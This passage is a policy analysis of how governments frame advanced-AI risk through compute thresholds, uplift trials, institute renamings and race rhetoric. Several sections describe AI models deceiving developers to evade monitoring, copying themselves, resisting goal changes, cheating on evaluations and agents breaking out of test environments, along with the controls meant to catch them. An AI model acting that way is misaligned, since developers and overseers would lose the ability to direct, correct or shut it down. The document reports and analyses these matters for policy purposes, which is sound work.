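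EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training uses more than 10^25 operations, but the provider can contest this under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 51*). This discretion makes the European threshold less rigid than the American one.

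The fears behind the category appear in Recital 110, part of the explanatory text that guides how courts read the law but imposes no duties itself. The recital, available on ai-act-law.eu as *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, cites "international approaches" that have identified "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which comes close to recursive self-improvement, along with weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation.

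The European Commission's *Recital 110* keeps more of the AGI concern than the American definition did, but it limits the scale of the harm. The most extreme event it describes is a chain reaction whose damage could spread across a whole city, community or field of activity, whereas supporters of the 2023 statement on extinction were concerned about the loss of all humanity.

Providers of models that cross the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* specifies that the evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that they should take place before the model first goes on the market. The category has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The Commission's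 power to fine providers followed a year later.

### California and New York

After the federal order was revoked, states adopted its compute threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of frontier models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

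The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is by the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This wording removes the ambiguity in Biden's order by specifying that the model itself does the evading. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

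New York's RAISE Act began with a narrower definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but it also covered some cheaper models derived from a qualifying one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Rule | What counts as over the line | What this triggers | Status |
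|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and test results | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption the provider can contest), or designation | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2, 2025 |
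| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published model reports and incident reports; a public risk plan from large developers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, for large developers | A public safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

These rules all require companies to examine or disclose something, but none requires them to stop at the threshold, though some people who feared AGI, including Ian Hogarth before he joined the British government, had wanted to slow development.

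### Where the count fails

Each year, developers get more capability from the same number of operations as they find better data and training methods. Hooker tracked models with 13 billion parameters or fewer on a public ranking of openly available models. In about two years, the best daily scores among them rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent. She also found small models that easily beat much larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

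A more famous case came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. The estimate above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, for a model that competed with leading American ones. Applying the formula to all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. Hooker had complained that no rule explained how to count models of this design. The EU's wording, which refers to computation "used for its training", supports the smaller figure.

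Distillation is a more deliberate way to stay under a threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student" that is almost as capable. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student could stay below 10^25, but the EU can still classify it by its capabilities. The AI Act also counts the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which closes part of the gap. New York's original bill named distillation.

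Models can also improve after their training compute has been counted. They may use more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or choosing the best of many attempts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model just under the EU threshold would perform like one trained with twice the American threshold. Fine-tuning adds little to the count because it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

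This matters especially for loss of control. Participants in the Capitol roundtable worried about systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, and much of that ability comes from tools, long reasoning and cooperation between several models. Hooker noted that training compute is measured for a single model, while risk depends on the whole system around it.

Thresholds can also cover more models than intended. By mid-2025, two years after GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number of new ones rising each year. Many of these will be ordinary products by then. A fixed threshold can therefore include harmless models, and it can still miss a dangerous one that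 was trained efficiently.

### Sara Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI when she wrote her essay, concluded that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She based this partly on the evidence about small models. She also argued that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to set a threshold. The biological threshold in Biden's order illustrates the problem. One model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming notably more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

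Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for. They regard computation as an "initial filter" that selects models for a closer look. Evaluations of what a model can do should then determine which safety measures it needs. Other laws use similar thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users, although a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful. Risk estimates and capability tests would be more accurate than compute thresholds, but they are harder to carry out and mostly come too late to guide training.

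Their defense works well against the objection that thresholds catch harmless models. A company that files an unnecessary report loses some time, and in Europe it can argue for its model to be removed from the category. The defense works less well against the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models, because models below the threshold aren't flagged for testing. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that regulators can update the number. This is reasonable for the general trend, but a single distilled model can fall below the threshold immediately. In the EU, the Commission can address this by designating such models itself, but SB 53 provides no similar power.

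Updating a threshold is also difficult because there are reasons to move it either way. One reason to lower it is that less computation now produces the same abilities. But cheaper chips bring more small companies over the threshold, and experience may show that the models above it are safe, which are both reasons to raise it. The AI Act, in a clause that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, directs the Commission to amend the number when technology requires it, but does not specify how to weigh these reasons.

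Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several kinds of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers that draws on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would have the same weakness as the word "frontier", because the top tenth of models would qualify every year whether they were harmless or close to AGI.

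When she wrote, Biden's threshold covered no known deployed model, so she inferred that it was about dangers that officials expected from future ones. Her most useful criticism was that governments should spell out those dangers, because otherwise nobody could judge whether the rule was likely to prevent them. Officials who feared AGI and officials who only wanted to know what the big companies were doing could both support 10^26 without revealing that they disagreed. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, took the second view of the Biden order. It called the threshold a "plausible first draft" for getting a few companies to talk to the government, but doubted that it could support anything more demanding.

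### Order 14409 and the classified test

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, contains no compute threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead directs the Treasury and the security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

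The public text therefore names a category without defining it, as the Congressional Research Service observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) added that "advanced cyber capabilities" is also undefined, and that the classified process will apparently determine its meaning. In August, The Next Web reported that officials had finished the framework on time and that both the benchmarks and the threshold were secret. In *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) found that only companies that chose to take part would learn the details.

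Designation has little formal effect. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any mandatory license. But the administration has other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

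The order replaces a count of the computation used to train a model with a test of what the model can do. Such a test could catch a distilled model that stays under 10^25 operations, or one that improved after training. Because the test is secret, developers would also find it harder to train a model to pass it. However, a company can't work out its status from its own records, although it may ask the government about a model still in development. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the standard is sensible or whether officials have changed it. The order doesn't prevent the NSA from using computation to choose which models to test first, as Heim and Koessler would recommend. The EU also still uses computation to decide which models it presumes to be risky, and California uses it to decide which ones to regulate.

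The new test is more closely tied to a real danger than a count of operations is, but hacking is the only danger it covers. A model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order has no equivalent of the 2023 clause on evading human control. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The requirement applies to the AI that national security agencies adopt for their own use.

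## Weapons uplift and the change from "safety" to "security"

British and American officials had been asking since 2023 whether a model helps someone build a weapon or attack a network, and the secret hacking test in Order 14409 addresses a version of that question. The question is much narrower than whether a model is close to AGI, so officials could act on part of the AGI concern without deciding what AGI is. In 2025 both governments also removed the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to study advanced AI.

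### A question an agency can own

AGI could do harm in almost any field, and no single ministry covers that range. Officials made the worry manageable by narrowing it. They moved from what a machine might do to what a person might do with it, then from every possible harm to a few weapons that governments already feared, and finally from future systems to the model a company was about to release. The 2023 US order had put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons first among its examples of dangerous tasks. After this narrowing, a team of scientists could test whether a particular model would help someone make such a weapon.

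An international convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, US federal law makes possessing one a crime, and most countries punish hacking. An official who tests whether a model can help someone commit these crimes therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone that the outcome would be bad, whereas people who worry about AGI usually have to argue first that it is possible.

Governments also already employ the experts. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the British institute's new name, lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. The American institute works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023)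 argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge.

Concerns about weapons also involve a recognizable enemy. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", an aim that is hard to oppose. The White House recommended weapons and cyber evaluations in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Bullock (2025) put them at the top of *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* and thought that preparing for such risks should be a bipartisan priority.

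### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. To measure it, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and split them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same tasks, the same time and the same access to the internet, but only one may use the model. The researchers then compare the results, often as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

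A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to build a weapon, so uplift trials also rely on a stand-in, in this case safer tasks that call for similar skills.

The largest public trial of laboratory work took place over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped lab. The trial had five tasks, which together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no protocols or advice on the equipment, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six participants had only the internet.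 The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a ratio of 0.79. Because so few people succeeded, this ratio is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter.

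Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, the easiest of the three central tasks, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, and people without them grew more convinced that they were missing something.

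*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found far more uplift on computer-based work. It compared novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best out of them.

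The two results are compatible. A model can explain what to do, but a novice still has to do it by hand, and manual skill is hard to learn from text. The laboratory result is more relevant to an official who wants to know whether a model could enable a novice to make a weapon, but it takes longer to obtain and is less certain. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and companies had released newer models by then. Long laboratory trials will usually cover older models than the ones a government has to make decisions about.

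Companies have acted on quicker tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on the model because the company could no longer rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training. This was a precaution rather than a finding that the danger had arrived, since the laboratory trial shows that having a good plan is not the same as being able to make a weapon.

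Earlier trials had found less. In January 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same month, the research organization RAND reported on small teams that had spent up to seven weeks planning imaginary biological attacks. Expert judges found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model.

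Governments had adopted the concern about weapons by the autumn of 2023, before either of these trials, and the first results gave it little support. Officials who found AGI too speculative had replaced it with a danger that was also unproven but could be checked.

US officials are now turning uplift measurement into a standard. On November 24, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on draft practices for measuring uplift. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI," the government's new abbreviation for all AI. A month earlier, the company Scale AI had published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with NIST's AI testing center. The government chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*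 (2026), the roughly 30 models that Scale tested generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. DualChem tests models alone, so it measures what a model could offer a novice, not what the novice would manage to do with it.

### London drops "safety"

Britain's institute began with a broad remit. The 2023 policy paper set four priorities for its tests: "dual-use" abilities that criminals or attackers could exploit, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, the institute would look for models that could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human intervention. It might also track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

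Few official texts have kept as much of the AGI concern as this paper, which covered general capability and loss of control, described the loop that could speed up AI research, and reported some experts' fear of "catastrophic and permanent" consequences. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's advice that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. She also wanted to move the discussion from the speculative toward the empirical, and tests for weapons uplift suited that aim.

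On February 14, 2025, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The press release listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study, but not loss of control. The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

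Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The founding paper does not support this, because it included bias and discrimination in one of the four priorities. He may still have been right about how the staff had spent their time. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute and had once warned of "God-like AI", also said that it had focused on security from the start.

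Kyle raised loss of control again in the same statement, but in different words. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious people, and said that the country must not ignore them. He repeated the warning that day in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, after explaining that the new name matched what the public expected of such an organization. Members of Parliament therefore received a fuller account of the institute's purpose than journalists had in Munich.

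The word "safety" had become hard to use precisely. In engineering, it traditionally means freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that in discussions of AI the word has stretched to include systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Because the word covered so much, a minister who wanted to end the work on bias could do so by replacing it. But "security" usually implies protection against an attacker, so the new name also fitted loss of control less well, even though Kyle gave no sign of wanting to abandon that subject.

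Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* declared AI safety dead and said the institute was now dedicated to countering cyber threats, though it also mentioned the planned work on child sexual abuse images. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* said the government was turning toward using AI in defense, and warned that weaknesses in the models themselves could threaten national security.

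The institute's later work supports Kyle's account, at least on loss of control, because it includes two projects on risks that could arise without a criminal or a foreign enemy. In April 2025, two months after the change of name, the institute published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and getting its own files out of a company's systems. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research.

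### Washington drops it too

The American change went further. In 2024 NIST had published a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. President Biden's national security memorandum that October gave the institute four subjects for its voluntary tests: cyber, biological and chemical risks, and "system autonomy".

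The new administration seems to have considered keeping the word "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29 that the change was days away and that an early draft of the announcement left the agency's responsibilities largely the same. On June 3 the institute instead became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list includes three of the four subjects from the 2024 memorandum, omitting system autonomy.

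"Such as" leaves room for other subjects, so the statement did not forbid work on autonomy. "Demonstrable" is more restrictive. Staff can demonstrate that a model answers questions about nerve agents, but much of the concern about AGI involves systems that do not exist yet. By the time anyone can demonstrate that a system is beyond human control, it may be too late to correct it.

Lutnick gave yet another explanation for the change. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he promised that the center would enhance American innovation. The center also gained duties that had little to do with dangerous models, such as assessing rival countries' AI and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Lutnick and Kyle were both distancing themselves from rules about speech or bias, and neither presented the new name as a judgment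 on AGI, but loss of control also became less visible as a concern.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, nevertheless saw the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was fair about weapons and hacking. The center kept its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, although MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that officials renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities. In 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives almost the same remit as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the demonstrable risks.

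The center does publish some work on control. Its research blog has covered agents that cheat on evaluations, and in October 2026 it issued joint guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. But the public sees less of its findings on particular models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a center with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research, and says that Congress began asking in August why the reports on individual systems had stopped. The center receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, so its choice of chemistry over autonomy for a new test matters.

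### Europe lists loss of control beside weapons

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows that an official list of security risks can include loss of control. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security must assess four risks for every model in the law's "systemic risk" category: help with CBRN weapons, help with large cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

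The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to having goals changed. It describes what people fear about AGI and superintelligence without using either term.

| Body and date | Risks it named | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
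| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Dual-use abilities, effects on society, weak safeguards, loss of control | One of four priorities |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Missing from the examples; Kyle raised it separately |
| US AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, system autonomy | Partly covered by "system autonomy" |
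| US CAISI, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Missing |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control | One of four required risks |

A developer could satisfy the American list with a good chemistry test and a good hacking test, but under the European code it would also have to examine how its model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The code lists "propensities" that companies should consider, meaning a model's tendencies as opposed to its abilities. Companies can decline to sign the code, which weakens it. Meta refused in 2025, though it must still comply with the AI Act by other means.

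### The missing culprit

The main objection to the weapons question is that it covers only harm that a person sets out to cause. Uplift compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it has no meaning when nobody is attempting anything harmful. A model could show no uplift in biology and still deceive its developer. The usual remedies have the same limit. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, check who their customers are and guard their systems against thieves. These measures protect against outsiders, but they do little about a model that misbehaves on the developer's own computers before anyone else has used it.

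American policy in 2025 fits this objection well, but the guidance of October 2026 does not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the standards body NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator has set or the means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the agent to act. The definition therefore covers actions an agent takes on its own and excludes cases in which a hacker hijacks it.

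The guidance is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, the situation that worried participants in the Capitol roundtable. It advises them to monitor for unexpected activity, shut it down, strengthen containment before letting the agent resume, and notify the government. Most of this is ordinary practice for dealing with an intruder, and the guidance refers throughout to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The security vocabulary therefore needed little adapting to cover a system acting on its own.

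The guidance followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, so it is weak evidence that the weapons question would have led officials to the subject without those escapes. Officials had already given it some attention, though. On May 14, before the escapes, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. The resulting report, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". In the trade press, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) used the blunter word "rogue" for what the government called a control incident.

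Defenders of the security approach can reply that the same tests and staff serve both concerns. This is convincing for hacking, because a model that can break into a company's network for a criminal probably also has the skills to break out of a test environment by itself, so one test gives warning of both. People who test for misuse also have reason to study deception, since a model that cheats or hides its abilities would make their results unreliable. And an institute that hires people to run weapons tests can ask them to study autonomy when needed, as the British institute has done.

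The reply is much weaker for biology and chemistry. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices doesn't test whether a model would resist being shut down. Even a hacking test measures only ability. To learn about tendencies, researchers have to watch what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm, preferably when it hasn't detected that it is being watched. This requires different experiments, and an agency whose remit names only weapons and cyberattacks will find it harder to justify paying for them.

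Neither approach would register passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI. An uplift trial would record it as useful help, and there would be no control incident to report because the agents would be doing what their operators asked.

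## Race and dominance language as a carrier for AGI

The official American document that named AGI most prominently was about China and presented AGI as something to win. On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

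### The Commission's proposal

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists this recommendation first among the ten most important of the Commission's 32, and all 12 members voted for the report. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for the AI supply chain, the highest priority in American defense procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The recommendation contains nothing about testing the resulting system or keeping it under control.

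The Commission gave few details about the project. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* for Reuters that it offered no specific investment strategies. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Congress has not funded the program, though it later told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI.

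The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half describes AGI and the second describes superintelligence. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Lovely objected that this definition doesn't make clear what success would mean. The distinction matters even if the Commission expected superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI, because the people running a program to "acquire" something need to know when they have acquired it, and many of the people who fear AGI regard the step from human-level to superhuman systems as the most dangerous part.

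### The evidence that China was racing

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for support for this claim in the 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendation to build it.

The report does contain plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), describes a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, heavy spending on chips and data centers, and military purchases. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from part of 2020, 119 concerned AI, and more than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or surveillance and reconnaissance. None of this requires a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

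The same chapter describes China as behind in most of what AGI would need. The USCC judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited industry insiders who said Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, who said they were two years behind. It also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back, because developers had to prepare thousands of questions that their models would refuse to answer. Some analysts believed that the best Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-4 by June 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released it.

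These facts leave Helberg's claim unsupported, but they don't refute the recommendation, because a country can sensibly race to keep a lead. Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is fair as a warning about evidence, although Lovely did not claim to know that China had no such program.

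The 2017 plan's industry target is weak evidence of what Chinese officials wanted in 2024, because they wrote it five years before ChatGPT. The plan aimed for a Chinese AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely took as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition, since AGI would presumably be worth far more.

The Commission soon began promoting other goals. In its 2025 report, covered in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), it called for a large quantum computing program and predicted that "whoever leads" in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy. Kuiken had told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on AGI. In August 2026, Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", as quoted in Chinese translation in 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞*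 (2026).

The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, is about China's attempt to control the AI "stack", from silicon wafers to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's recommendations include independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before they are put to sensitive uses in the United States. The same month, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee compared such models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at public expense. The committees were worried about dependence on a foreign supplier, which would be a problem even if AI stopped improving.

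### "Winning the Race"

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race". In his opening statement to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), President Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three senior officials signed the introduction, which Chiang reproduces, and called the plan "our roadmap to victory". One of them, Marco Rubio, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the press release (White House, 2025).

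Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" appears in the plan. The think tank CNAS had welcomed the omission, but Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticized it because such systems would make it even harder to understand how an AI reaches its answers. The plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, a country wins by gaining market share for its chips and models in other countries, whereas the Commission had wanted to build AGI.

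The plan nevertheless contains several measures that people worried about AGI had been asking for.

| Subject | What the plan tells agencies to do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Start a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; invite academics to test AI systems for weaknesses | Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense |
| Evaluations | Publish testing guidelines, build testbeds, and meet with researchers at least twice a year | Reliability, especially in regulated industries |
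| National security risks | Test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with developers | American models show what adversaries will soon have |
| Biosecurity | Make federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers | AI could help malicious people make pathogens |
| Incident response | Add AI to the government's plans for cyber incidents | A failure could disrupt critical services |

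Researchers who fear loss of control regard interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one of the few ways to find out whether a model is deceiving them. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) states that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which is unusually frank for an official document about dominance.

### Does race language carry caution with it?

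These measures seem to support the hopeful theory that officials can get caution into policy by presenting it as part of a race. The advocacy group ARI found six areas in which the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk while keeping America's lead. It also thought many of the provisions reflected a growing bipartisan consensus. A Republican official could support all of them without sounding like an opponent of AI.

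The White House openly put interpretability and evaluations in the plan's headings. According to the plan, the United States needs breakthroughs in control so that it can use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". Control is valuable here because it lets the military use more AI. Someone who fears AGI also wants control in order to know when not to use a system.

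This difference doesn't matter for much of the research, because a DARPA scientist can learn to detect deception in a model whatever the grant application said. It matters when caution would slow development. No measure in the table requires an AI developer to delay a release, fix a dangerous model or even submit it for testing. The strictest one, on synthetic DNA, binds laboratories and their suppliers. Where the plan deals directly with rules for AI companies, it favors speed. It tells agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulation, on the grounds that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep its lead.

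The 2023 executive order had already provided for model testing and DNA screening in the language of safety, so race language was not needed to get these measures adopted. It may, however, have helped them survive a change of government. The Trump administration revoked the order but brought back parts of it under a new heading. This is an achievement for people who care about those parts, but it also shows the limits of the method. Testing returned as something agencies and companies do together, and the duty to report large training runs did not return.

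### The Genesis Mission

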